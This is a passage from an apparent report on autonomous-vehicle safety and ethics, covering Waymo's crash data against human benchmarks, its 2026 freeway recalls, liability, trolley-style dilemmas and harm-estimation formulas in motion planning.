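In one such simulation, Waymo tested its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had set off the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because software that doesn't drink or speed will avoid setting off many crashes by driving normally. But developers can learn little from reconstructions of human crashes about mistakes that only software makes.

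A developer that writes its own safety case also decides how much evidence is enough. Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that certification for open roads should combine self-certification with third-party audits and tests.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes enough data to compare its cars with human drivers after release. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. There were 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

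Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. They adjusted the count of human injury crashes upward because an estimated 32% never reach the police. They counted crashes involving Waymo vehicles regardless of who caused them or who was hurt.

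| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |

On these figures, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all better off, as Recommendation 1 requires. People in other cars probably gain less than Waymo's own passengers. Crashes in which an airbag opened in the Waymo car fell by 95%, while crashes in which only another vehicle's airbags opened fell by a little over half. The second group is all airbag crashes minus the first.

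The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo had its worst problems in 2026, and doesn't adjust for time of day. It also pools all software releases, so it cannot show whether each update met Recommendation 1.

The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Older cars seem to explain little of the gap. The reinsurer Swiss Re led a study, in collaboration with Waymo, of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody has good figures for how far they drive. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline on Waymo's results.

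*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent assessment from IIHS, the insurers' research institute, compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. US rules at the time made companies report even tiny scrapes, which human drivers rarely report to the police, so the researchers read the account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

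The results for some groups and places were much less certain. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, with a margin of error from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's later figures for cyclists, 9 injury crashes compared with an expected 65, suggest that the earlier result was due to chance. In Austin, two crashes in about half a million miles put Waymo's crash rate 3% above that of human drivers.

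Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, though having fewer people at risk may also be a real benefit. Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as injury crashes.

The study's analysis is independent, but the mileage and most of the crash descriptions came from Waymo. The choice of human benchmark also makes a big difference. Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 human injury crashes per million miles, far below Waymo's benchmark of 3.77, partly because they covered whole urban areas and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than their figure, even though this comparison counts minor Waymo crashes and leaves out unreported human ones. I think the evidence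 that Waymo injures fewer people on city streets is strong, but the exact size of the reduction depends on the method.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

The US road death rate has recently been about 1.1 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, and chance has a large effect on such small numbers. Over that distance, a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 43% chance of two deaths or fewer, and a 5% chance of none.

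The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting a crash between two cars twice. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's mileage would be involved in about six fatal crashes.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. This is weak evidence, since a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately in its newer data, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It does report about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, which sets a rough upper limit on the number of fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, Waymo's fatal crash rate would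 be about half the human rate for city streets, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about 15% of the time.

If Waymo's cars killed people at half the national rate, they would have to drive about a billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that they were safer. Human drivers would cause about 11 deaths over that distance, and Waymo's cars would have to cause five or fewer for the difference to meet the usual standard of statistical significance. If their death rate were only 10% lower, they would have to drive about 25 billion miles.

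Under Recommendation 1, the count would restart with every update. Waymo's human benchmark implies about 75 injury crashes over 20 million miles, enough for a useful comparison, but the national death rate implies only 0.2 deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore want developers to also track near-collisions and individual functions such as traffic light recognition.

### Repairing a known fault

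Rule 11 of the Ethics Commission requires manufacturers and operators to keep monitoring the systems they deliver and to improve them where possible and reasonable. Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 shows how difficult this can be.

In mid-April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to federal documents cited by The American Bazaar (2026). Waymo restricted its freeway driving in the city while it worked on a fix. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars drove into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company suspended all freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue the recall described in the previous section. The recall was a software update that began on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a summary of the recall data.

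NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might wrongly prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards. The second resembles a badly chosen weight in a cost function, which makes the car drive into one hazard to avoid another.

The repair did not solve the problem. A later recall notice, summarised in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software again on 6 November, but three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

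California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), the department acted partly because three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 and partly because a Waymo car had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the Highway 101 incident.

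The company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. On 19 November it filed two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. At the end of November, one of the two problems still had no fix.

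Waymo's quickest remedy was to shrink its cars' operational design domain, the places and conditions in which they may drive. After the May incidents, it took the cars off freeways within a day, while the software update took four weeks. Waymo responded similarly to a fault involving flooded roads. According to NHTSA, it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy.

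Returning to the freeways was riskier, because Waymo would then find out on public roads whether the repair worked. Whether that was reasonable depends on how thoroughly the company had tested the repair first. The repeat incidents in October were a strong reason to stop again, but Waymo did not pause freeway rides everywhere until after California had acted.

Waymo's crash comparison would not show any of this, because it leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. Regulators need records of dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody.

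Crash records have serious gaps. Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 federal reports to 977 separate incidents, and companies had completely blacked out some of the descriptions. US rules do not require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel, so outsiders cannot calculate a reliable crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage secret. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location.

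### How soon to release

The case for early release is that human drivers keep injuring people while developers perfect their software. By Waymo's figures, its cars prevent about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of human drivers. At that rate, if a service would have replaced 100 million miles of human driving a year, delaying it by a year would mean roughly 300 more injury crashes.

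The benefit depends on which trips the cars replace. If someone would otherwise have taken a train, the robotaxi ride probably adds risk. Robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. But at Waymo's current injury crash rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before such crashes increased.

Waymo also cites a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is unsurprising if the early cars really are safer, because each year of waiting then loses some benefit. The harder problem is knowing whether they are safer. A developer that believes its new system is 10% safer could easily be wrong, and its cars would have to drive billions of miles before the death rate revealed the error.

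A serious mistake can also delay the benefits of self-driving cars. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down driverless programmes. One happened in 2018, when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and the other was the Cruise crash described in the previous section.

Critics of early release also object that pedestrians and cyclists never agreed to take part in a test. Passengers choose to ride and the company hopes to profit, while people outside the car only bear the risk. But those people never agreed to the risk from human drivers either. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of this association of US state road safety offices, complains that people expect automated cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

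Adkins's argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the cars reduce the risk to people outside them. A pedestrian who is safer around automated cars has little to complain about, even if nobody consulted her. She has good reason to object if her risk rises so that passengers can be safer. Developers who can show that they meet Recommendation 1 therefore answer much of the objection about consent.

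Developers cannot show this fully before the first release. Bonnefon and colleagues write in Recommendation 3 that experiments should not put road users' lives in danger, which would rule out all testing on open roads if taken literally. More practically, they also propose testing in stages and protecting people who don't know about the test, for example by keeping a safety driver on board or limiting where the car may go. Developers could decide in advance which results would make them stop, and expand the service as evidence accumulates.

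The Ethics Commission accepts that introducing safer systems may be a moral duty. But it opposes forcing people to use them merely because they improve safety overall, since it also values people's freedom to drive themselves.

### When a developer is at fault

Even a fleet that causes less harm overall than human drivers will injure some people, and its overall safety record does not show whether the developer did anything wrong in a particular crash.

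The Ethics Commission compares collision avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills somebody, the death "remains a wrong", but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise the risk. The same standard protects careful developers of automated cars from being liable for every crash. The standard also becomes stricter over time, because one can reasonably expect more from a company that already knows about a fault. For example, Waymo would have a weaker excuse for a crash in a closed lane in November than for one in April.

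The comparison with airbags is weak in one important respect, because an airbag works only once a crash has begun and mainly protects people who chose to ride in the car. An automated driving system chooses the speed and the route through traffic, and may injure people who had no say in using it. Victims might also struggle to prove what a company could reasonably have done, since most of the evidence is in its software and internal records.

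In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), the law professor William Widen and Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica collision, propose a rule that avoids much of this problem. Courts would judge the software by the standard of a careful human driver and hold the manufacturer liable for negligence when the software falls short. If the car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim would have to show only that a careful driver would have stopped, without finding the error in the code. The fleet's good average would be no defence, just as thirty years without a crash does not excuse a human driver who runs a red light.

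A human standard may, however, be too low for a machine. Software that can monitor every direction and react in a fraction of a second might avoid crashes that even a careful person could not. If the law requires only what a person would have done, the developer could escape liability for failing to use those abilities. Courts could keep the human standard as a minimum and still allow claims that the design was defective, but victims would then need expert evidence again in the harder cases.

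The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin worry in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) that manufacturers might abandon a technology that saves lives if they had to bear the full cost of every crash. Blaming the person in the car for failing to intervene would be unfair once people can no longer be expected to notice danger in time. They suggest that users could share responsibility as a group, since all of them take part in an activity that puts others at risk and it is largely luck whose car hits someone. Users could pay for the harm through a tax or compulsory insurance.

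This gives victims a reliable source of money, but it charges people who cannot change how the car drives and gives the developer, who can, less reason to improve it. Liability also seems less likely to deter developers if their cars are as safe as Waymo's. At that level of safety, a company that paid for every injury crash involving its cars, whoever caused it, would pay for fewer than a fifth as many crashes per mile as the human benchmark, although courts might award more against a large company than against a private driver.

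Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that no-fault schemes could compensate some victims without proof that anyone was at fault, while investigators could still pursue a developer for avoidable harm. Such a scheme would work best if each developer's contribution rose with the harm its cars caused, because a flat fee would cost a careless company no more than a careful one.

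## Whether prevention removes the need for crash rules

Hardly anyone disputes that developers should prevent emergencies where they reasonably can. Some engineers and philosophers also claim that a developer who does this well enough doesn't need to decide whom the car should endanger when it can't avoid a crash. If they are right, good engineering removes the problem that crash ethics is mostly about.

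Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016) sums up the attitude in its headline. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir en cas d'accident* (2026), from a French car site, reports a bolder claim by David Twohig, a car expert who has worked for Waymo. Twohig calls the trolley problem a myth because, in theory, a self-driving car could never face a crash it cannot prevent. The site expresses doubt about this in its summary, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?").

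Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, is more cautious. In Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025), she says that the company talks about "when" its cars will be in fatal crashes, not "whether", and plans for them. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the theory that the car can always prevent the crash. It doesn't show that dilemmas will occur, though, because a fatal crash need not involve a choice between victims.

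Iagnemma, writing from within the industry, argues more carefully in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* that a human driver faces a real trolley problem only if three unlikely things coincide. The driver must see the collision coming early enough to consider another path. Only one other path must be available, and it must also end in a fatal collision. The driver must still have time to steer onto that path.

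One objection is that a car with better sensors and faster reactions would have time to choose in emergencies where a person would crash. Iagnemma replies that the same abilities let the car avoid the collision or at least slow down first. Both effects are plausible, but he gives no figures to show which is larger.

### Always keeping a way out

The engineering argument for the strong claim goes back at least to *Disarming the trolley problem* (2016), in which Rolf Johansson and Jonas Nilsson argue that self-driving cars do not need to choose whom to kill. They propose that the car adjust its driving before anything goes wrong. For example, it would slow down where lanes are narrow or corners sharp, so that an emergency stop could not carry it out of its lane. If the car always has a manoeuvre available that harms nobody, it never faces a dilemma.

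Reserving a manoeuvre works well against stationary objects, but other people can make that manoeuvre impossible. A car can only make progress by assuming limits on what others will do (see the section on avoiding emergencies). When someone exceeds those limits, the car may have no harmless option left. More cautious assumptions make such emergencies rarer, but a car cannot eliminate them and still drive.

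Defenders of the strong claim can accept this and still argue that the car has no real choice in the few emergencies that remain.

### Why braking is usually best

In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, Davnall (2019) considers a well-maintained car that is about to hit something and would hit something else if it swerved, with no other vehicle involved. She concludes that the car should always brake as hard as it can in a straight line.

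The main reason is tyre grip. A tyre can exert only so much force on the road before it starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less well than a rolling one. Braking and steering use the same grip, so a car that swerves must either brake less or risk a skid.

Suppose a car's tyres allow 8 m/s² of acceleration in total, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h, 10 m from a pedestrian, when its brakes take effect. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits her at about 21 km/h. If it uses 6 m/s² to steer, only about 5.3 m/s² is left for braking (the two forces act at right angles, and 6² + 5.3² is roughly 8²). It moves 2 m sideways in about 0.8 seconds and just misses her, but it is still travelling at about 39 km/h towards anyone in its new path.

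That difference in speed matters because, according to a study Davnall cites, a pedestrian hit at 50 km/h is more than twice as likely to die as one hit at 40 km/h and more than five times as likely as one hit at 30 km/h. A skidding car may also spin and hit something with its side, which protects its occupants less than its front does. In another study she cites, impacts at 30 mph killed 3% of drivers in frontal collisions and 25% of drivers struck on their side of the car.

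Swerving also requires information that the car is unlikely to have. The verge may hide a ditch, and a group of two people may hide a third. Schoolchildren who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car steers towards it. Other road users at least expect a car to brake in its lane. Personal details, such as whether a pedestrian has a criminal record, would be even harder to obtain. The car would have no time to look them up in an emergency, so it would have to collect them about everyone, all the time.

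Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also concludes that braking should be the default, at least until cars can manage the uncertainties of swerving. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but the article is academic work and does not represent the company's views. Hölzer cites a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for everyone, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's new path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

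### Where the braking argument runs out

At higher speeds, steering can avoid a collision that braking cannot. With the same tyres, a car at 100 km/h needs about 48 m to stop but only about 23 m to move 2 m sideways. If the next lane is empty, a car that does not swerve will hit someone needlessly. Davnall's rule doesn't require the car to stay in its lane in this case, because the rule covers only cases where both paths lead to a collision. But the software will rarely be certain that the next lane is empty. Swerving at 95% certainty puts more risk on anyone undetected in that lane, while waiting for 99.9% puts more risk on the person ahead. Developers have to choose that threshold, even if they never discuss trolley problems.

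Davnall also admits that crashes with several vehicles have no easy answer. When a heavy truck veers into the car's lane, stopping does little to soften the impact, and mounting a low kerb may be safer if the pavement is clear. When a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a truck close behind, braking as hard as possible may cause a worse crash than driving over the tarpaulin. She still thinks a general policy of braking is worth considering, because software that often judged objects ahead to be harmless would sometimes be wrong. Such a policy helps even less in Goodall's scene at the crossing, where the automated car has already stopped and must either stay or pull away.

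More fundamentally, "brake in a straight line" is itself a crash rule. It determines that the car will hit whoever is in front of it, and the developer adopts it in advance for reasons that others can dispute. Davnall gives good grounds for thinking that the right rule is usually simple, which is different from not needing one. An engineer at Google whom she quotes was careful to say that the answer is "almost always" to slam on the brakes. (Whether staying in lane is also neutral between people is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

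A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* proposes another rule that seems to reduce the problem. Road users owe each other a duty of care, and if someone breaches it and creates an emergency, the car should resolve the conflict with that person without involving anyone else. For instance, it should not swerve into a law-abiding driver's car to avoid a bicycle. This spares developers from comparing possible victims, but it doesn't cover emergencies that nobody caused. If a tree falls across the road, no one has breached a duty, so the rule can't determine where the car should go.

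### How rare dilemmas are

How often dilemmas happen depends on what counts as one. The philosopher Geoff Keeling's definition, which Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez quote in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, requires the car to choose between two actions and to predict the consequences of each with certainty. Real cars can't do this, so they will never face a dilemma in Keeling's sense. Bonnefon and colleagues, the European Commission's expert group, use a broader definition, in which a dilemma is any situation where the car will inevitably harm at least one person or group and its behaviour will determine which. The harm can be a minor injury, and the software doesn't have to predict what is about to happen.

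Even these situations are probably rare, but large fleets drive so far that rare events add up. The table uses three invented rates. The middle columns apply them to the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven without a human driver by June 2026. The last column applies them to all driving in the United States, about 3.3 trillion miles a year. That total is calculated from figures in Defant (2026), *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, which gives 39,254 deaths in 2024 and a rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles.

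| One dilemma in every | Expected in Waymo's mileage | Chance of at least one | Per year if automated cars did all US driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million miles | 2.7 | 93% | 33,000 |
| 1 billion miles | 0.27 | 24% | 3,300 |
| 10 billion miles | 0.03 | 3% | 330 |

A record without dilemmas so far would therefore prove little. Even if Waymo could show that its cars had never met one, this would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above roughly one in 90 million miles.

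The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues add in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020) that a car would have trouble detecting that it was in a dilemma. The rarity of dilemmas makes this problem worse. Suppose they occur once in 100 million miles and the software recognises every one, but also raises a false alarm once in a million miles. About 99% of its alarms would then be false. If each alarm triggered a violent swerve, the special rule would probably injure more people than it saved.

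This is a strong argument against a separate "dilemma mode", but a much weaker one against choosing the cost function's ordinary weights well, because the function scores every path all the time, whether or not the car has detected a dilemma.

The rarity of dilemmas also matters for how developers spend their time. In *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically* (2021), the philosopher Björn Lundgren argues that deciding how safe automated cars must be is more pressing than deciding how they should crash. A rough calculation supports him. If dilemmas occurred once in a billion miles and a better crash rule saved one life in every ten dilemmas, the rule would save about 330 lives a year across all US driving. Making ordinary driving 1% safer would save about 390 at the 2024 death toll. But if automation had cut deaths by four fifths, a further 1% improvement would save only about 80. Crash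 rules could then matter relatively more, unless prevention had made dilemmas rarer by the same proportion.

### The ethics of an ordinary left turn

In his 2018 paper *Never Mind the Trolley*, which Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues discuss, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that trolley cases direct attention to the wrong part of driving. He would rather study how a car approaches a crossing with limited visibility, turns left across oncoming traffic or gets through a busy junction. These situations come up on almost every trip and involve trade-offs between safety, mobility, efficiency and the environment.

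Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, reaches a similar view from the mathematics of the software. She describes a self-driving car as solving a partially observable Markov decision process. The software never has complete information about the state of the world, so it uses probabilities to choose an action, observes what happens and chooses again. Unlike a trolley case, which has one decision with known results, driving involves a long series of small decisions, each of which changes the options for the next.

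Himmelreich and Roff also regard the trade-offs as political, and Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues develop this point further. They distinguish the moral question a driver faces, "What shall I do?", from the question a society faces when it decides how all its cars should behave, "What shall we do?" People who disagree about morality still need a common answer to the second question. This is a good reason not to leave the decision to a company's engineers, but it affects who should write the crash rule more than whether there should be one.

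Everyday driving and dilemmas are less separate than this argument suggests, though most of it seems right. The weights that determine how much room a car normally leaves a cyclist are still in the software when a van pulls out and takes that room away. A developer who has thought carefully about ordinary manoeuvres such as left turns has therefore already made some of the choices that matter in a crash, but they may not be the ones the developer would have made after thinking about the crash directly.

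### What the car does without a rule

A motion planner always produces some output, so the car will do something in a dilemma even if its developers never considered one. Its behaviour will then follow from weights and training data that they chose for other purposes.

Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain why that might still be the right decision. They imagine two programmers training a machine-learning system and arguing about which examples to use. One wants to include many unavoidable crashes, because it is so important that the car gets them right. The other objects that these crashes are rare and that training for them could make the car worse at ordinary driving, or even put it in emergencies more often.

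Suppose ordinary driving by a fleet kills 100 people a year and its dilemmas kill four. If training the cars on crash examples cut the four to three but made ordinary driving 2% more deadly, it would cause two more deaths and prevent one. Programmers who wanted to save as many people as possible should then leave those examples out, even though a car might sometimes steer into five people instead of one. Basl and Behrends conclude that a verdict about a trolley case may support a general principle without showing what a car should do in a crash that looks similar.

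This is probably the best reply that people who put prevention first can give to the point that leaving out crash rules is also a choice. It allows developers to leave them out, but only after comparing that option with the alternatives. The reply also depends on crash training making ordinary driving worse. If developers could add a simple fallback that left ordinary driving unchanged, they would lose this excuse for not having one. Geisslinger's research planner already has a fallback of this kind, which scores paths on risk alone.

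### Testing a principle with a case that never happens

Keeling argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020) that trolley cases can test principles even if no car ever encounters them. Goodall's example of the passenger left quadriplegic exposes a flaw in a rule that only compares harms. The flaw is worth knowing about even if that exact crash never happens, because the same rule would influence thousands of smaller decisions.

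Davnall doubts that one can first decide which outcomes are better and deal with risk afterwards. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried. Building a sports stadium carries a small risk that a worker will die, which the city could avoid by not building it. If the city asked whether sport was worth a human life, it would never build anything. It has to decide instead how much to spend on protecting the workers, and risk is part of that question from the start.

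Basl and Behrends suggest an easy fix, adding the uncertainty to the case. A philosopher could ask about a switch that has only an 80% chance of diverting the trolley, or about a bystander who may be liable for the result. This answers much of Davnall's objection, though the more realistic a case becomes, the harder it is to tell which feature people are responding to. Invented cases seem much more useful for finding bad principles than for deciding what a car should do in a particular crash.

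### The European experts' middle position

In Recommendation 6 of their report, Bonnefon and colleagues treat a dilemma as a "limit case of risk management", an extreme form of what the car does all the time. Developers therefore have to distribute risk fairly in ordinary driving, and the car's behaviour in a dilemma can follow from that. They do not have to work out the right outcome for every possible dilemma.

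Recommendation 5 concerns fairness to groups that suffer more harm than their share of road use would suggest. Suppose cyclists account for 2% of the hours people spend on the road but 8% of the deaths. Regulators could require developers to show how their cars reduce that disparity, for example by slowing down near cyclists or giving them more space. Total harm to other groups must not rise as a result. The experts see this as correcting an inequality that human driving has helped to create, and deny that it gives cyclists' safety greater value.

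Suppose a self-driving car is passing a cyclist on its right and has moved left, towards a line of parked vehicles, to give the cyclist more room. A driver suddenly opens the door of a parked vehicle and gets out, too close for the car to stop. The car's position and speed already largely determine who is in danger, so they could settle the dilemma even though nobody wrote a rule about cyclists and people getting out of cars.

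The experts give several reasons for this approach. Letting a car actively decide to hit a particular person may be illegal and unethical. It is hard to identify the moment when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. And developers need some confidence that they will not have to justify every tragic outcome from scratch.

They propose that the car's behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if two conditions are met. The car must have complied with the report's main ethical and legal principles, including the fair distribution of risk, throughout the sequence that led to the crash. There must also have been no "reasonable and practicable preceding actions" that would have prevented the dilemma.

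The second condition depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Almost any collision could have been avoided by driving slower, so a strict reading would excuse almost nothing. A lenient reading would excuse any car that kept to the industry's usual assumptions, however generous they were.

The test also looks mainly at how the car got into the dilemma. Suppose two cars end up in the same emergency, and neither was at fault for getting there. One brakes in its lane and the other steers half a metre to the left, so they injure different people. Both pass the test unless one of them broke another principle. The experts might accept that, since they doubt that anyone can regulate a car's exact behaviour in a dilemma. But the two developers still made different choices, and the people who were hurt may want to know why.

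### Reconstructing what could have prevented it

An investigator who applied this test would first have to find the last moment when the car could still have avoided harming anyone. Besides video of the impact, this would require the car's speed and position, what its sensors detected and when, how the software predicted each person would move, and which other paths it evaluated. A system that learned to drive from examples may not keep a readable list of rejected paths, in which case investigators would have to rerun the software in a simulation of the scene.

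They would then work backwards, asking whether the car could have slowed down, left a larger gap, changed lanes or taken another street. For each option, they would have to ask whether it made sense given the information available at the time, and whether it would have endangered someone else, such as a driver close behind.

Fair distribution of risk is harder to check, because investigators cannot judge it from a single crash. They would need each group's injury rate across the whole fleet, relative to how much that group uses the road, for the software version in use at the time.

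In the Santa Monica collision with a nine-year-old girl, less than a second passed between her appearance and the impact, if Waymo's figures are right and the car reacted and braked as assumed earlier. Almost everything worth arguing about therefore happened before she appeared. If investigators decided that a careful car would have driven past a school at 15 mph at drop-off time, and that this would have prevented the collision, the car would fail the second condition however well it braked.

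Even so, nothing in the NTSB's preliminary account suggests that the car had to choose between the girl and somebody else, although there was a queue of vehicles to its left. The same is true of a collision in London on 27 June 2026. According to *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style...* (O'Malley, 2026), a Waymo taxi was leaving a queue on the Old Kent Road to turn right into a side street when it collided with a motorbike coming the other way. Turning across oncoming traffic is the kind of everyday manoeuvre that Himmelreich thinks deserves more attention.

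Accounts like these would rarely reveal a dilemma anyway, because they describe the path the car took and not the ones it rejected. Bonnefon and colleagues want developers to record and review dilemmas, including those they identify only afterwards, and to share the data with safety agencies. Developers could go further and count every time the software found no path below a set level of expected harm, whether or not anyone was hurt. If they published those counts with their mileage, outsiders could replace the invented rates in the table with real ones.

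## How a car can be programmed to minimise harm

To apply the harm-avoidance principle when a car cannot prevent an emergency, developers have to decide what counts as harm, estimate how much each path would cause, and find a way to compare harm to different people.

### People, animals and property

Under rule 7 of the German Ethics Commission, protecting human life has top priority once a dangerous situation is unavoidable. Developers must program the car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Because animals can suffer, the Commission puts highly developed animals before property when no person is in danger and the damage is simple and calculable.

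The ranking is easy to apply when outcomes are certain. If a car can miss a child only by scraping a row of parked cars, it should scrape them. Small probabilities make the ranking harder to apply. If a dog runs into the road while another driver is close behind, braking hard would save the dog but give someone in the car behind an extra one-in-10,000 chance of whiplash. On a strict reading, the car has to hit the dog. Developers who find that absurd could ignore very small differences in injury risk, or give the dog a small weight in the cost function. Either way, they accept a little more risk to people for the sake of an animal, which the ranking seems to forbid.

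Damage to property can also injure people later. The Commission gives the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a big city's power grid. It admits that a car cannot consistently minimise injuries unless its software also estimates those that follow from property damage. But it kept the simple ranking because engineers can already build it and it should do the most good in most cases.

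An invented example shows how much can depend on that estimate. A car can hit either a motorcyclist, with an expected harm of 0.30, or a stationary fuel tanker, at a speed that would hurt nobody directly. The simple ranking selects the tanker. But if there is a 2% chance that the tank ruptures and burns 20 people nearby, with harm of 0.8 each, the expected harm of hitting the tanker is 0.02 × 20 × 0.8 = 0.32, slightly more than for the motorcyclist. If the chance is 1%, it is only 0.16.

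A car is unlikely to be able to determine which figure is right. But a camera could read the tanker's hazard plates, so developers could program the car to be especially cautious around such vehicles. It would be much harder to recognise that a metal cabinet by the road supplies electricity to a hospital.

### Estimating the harm

For injuries to people, the basic formula adds up the expected harm to everyone the path affects:

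expected harm of a path = p₁H₁ + p₂H₂ + … + pₙHₙ

Here p₁ is the first person's probability of being in a collision, and H₁ is the severity of the injury, from 0 to 1.

In the research planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, a neural network predicts where each road user will most likely be at each moment, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around that position. The planner combines this prediction with the shapes of the car and the other road user to calculate the chance that they collide.

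Severity depends heavily on how much a person's speed changes in the impact. For a road user A who collides with B, the planner estimates this change as:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

- m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users.
- v_A and v_B are their speeds.
- α is the angle between their directions of travel.

The square root is the closing speed of the two, and the fraction makes the change in speed larger for the lighter one. If a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. If the same car at the same speed hits a 15,000 kg truck head-on, and the truck is also travelling at 50 km/h, the car's speed changes by about 91 km/h and the truck's by about 9 km/h.

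A second formula converts the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to US crash data, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. The result is the estimated probability of at least a serious injury.

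This formula produces an S-shaped curve, so the benefit of braking depends on the speed. With invented constants (c₀ = 5, c₁ = 0.1 per km/h and c_area = 0), reducing the change in speed from 50 to 40 km/h lowers the harm from 0.50 to 0.27. Reducing it from 20 to 10 km/h lowers the harm only from 0.05 to 0.02.

Crash records can bias such a curve. Every crashed car in ordinary traffic had a driver, but many had nobody in the front passenger seat, so impacts on that side may look less harmful than they are for someone sitting there. Geisslinger and colleagues treated the two sides of the vehicle symmetrically to reduce this bias.

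The planner repeats the calculation for every moment of a path and uses the highest result for each person, because adding the results together would count the same possible collision many times.

### Two paths and two answers

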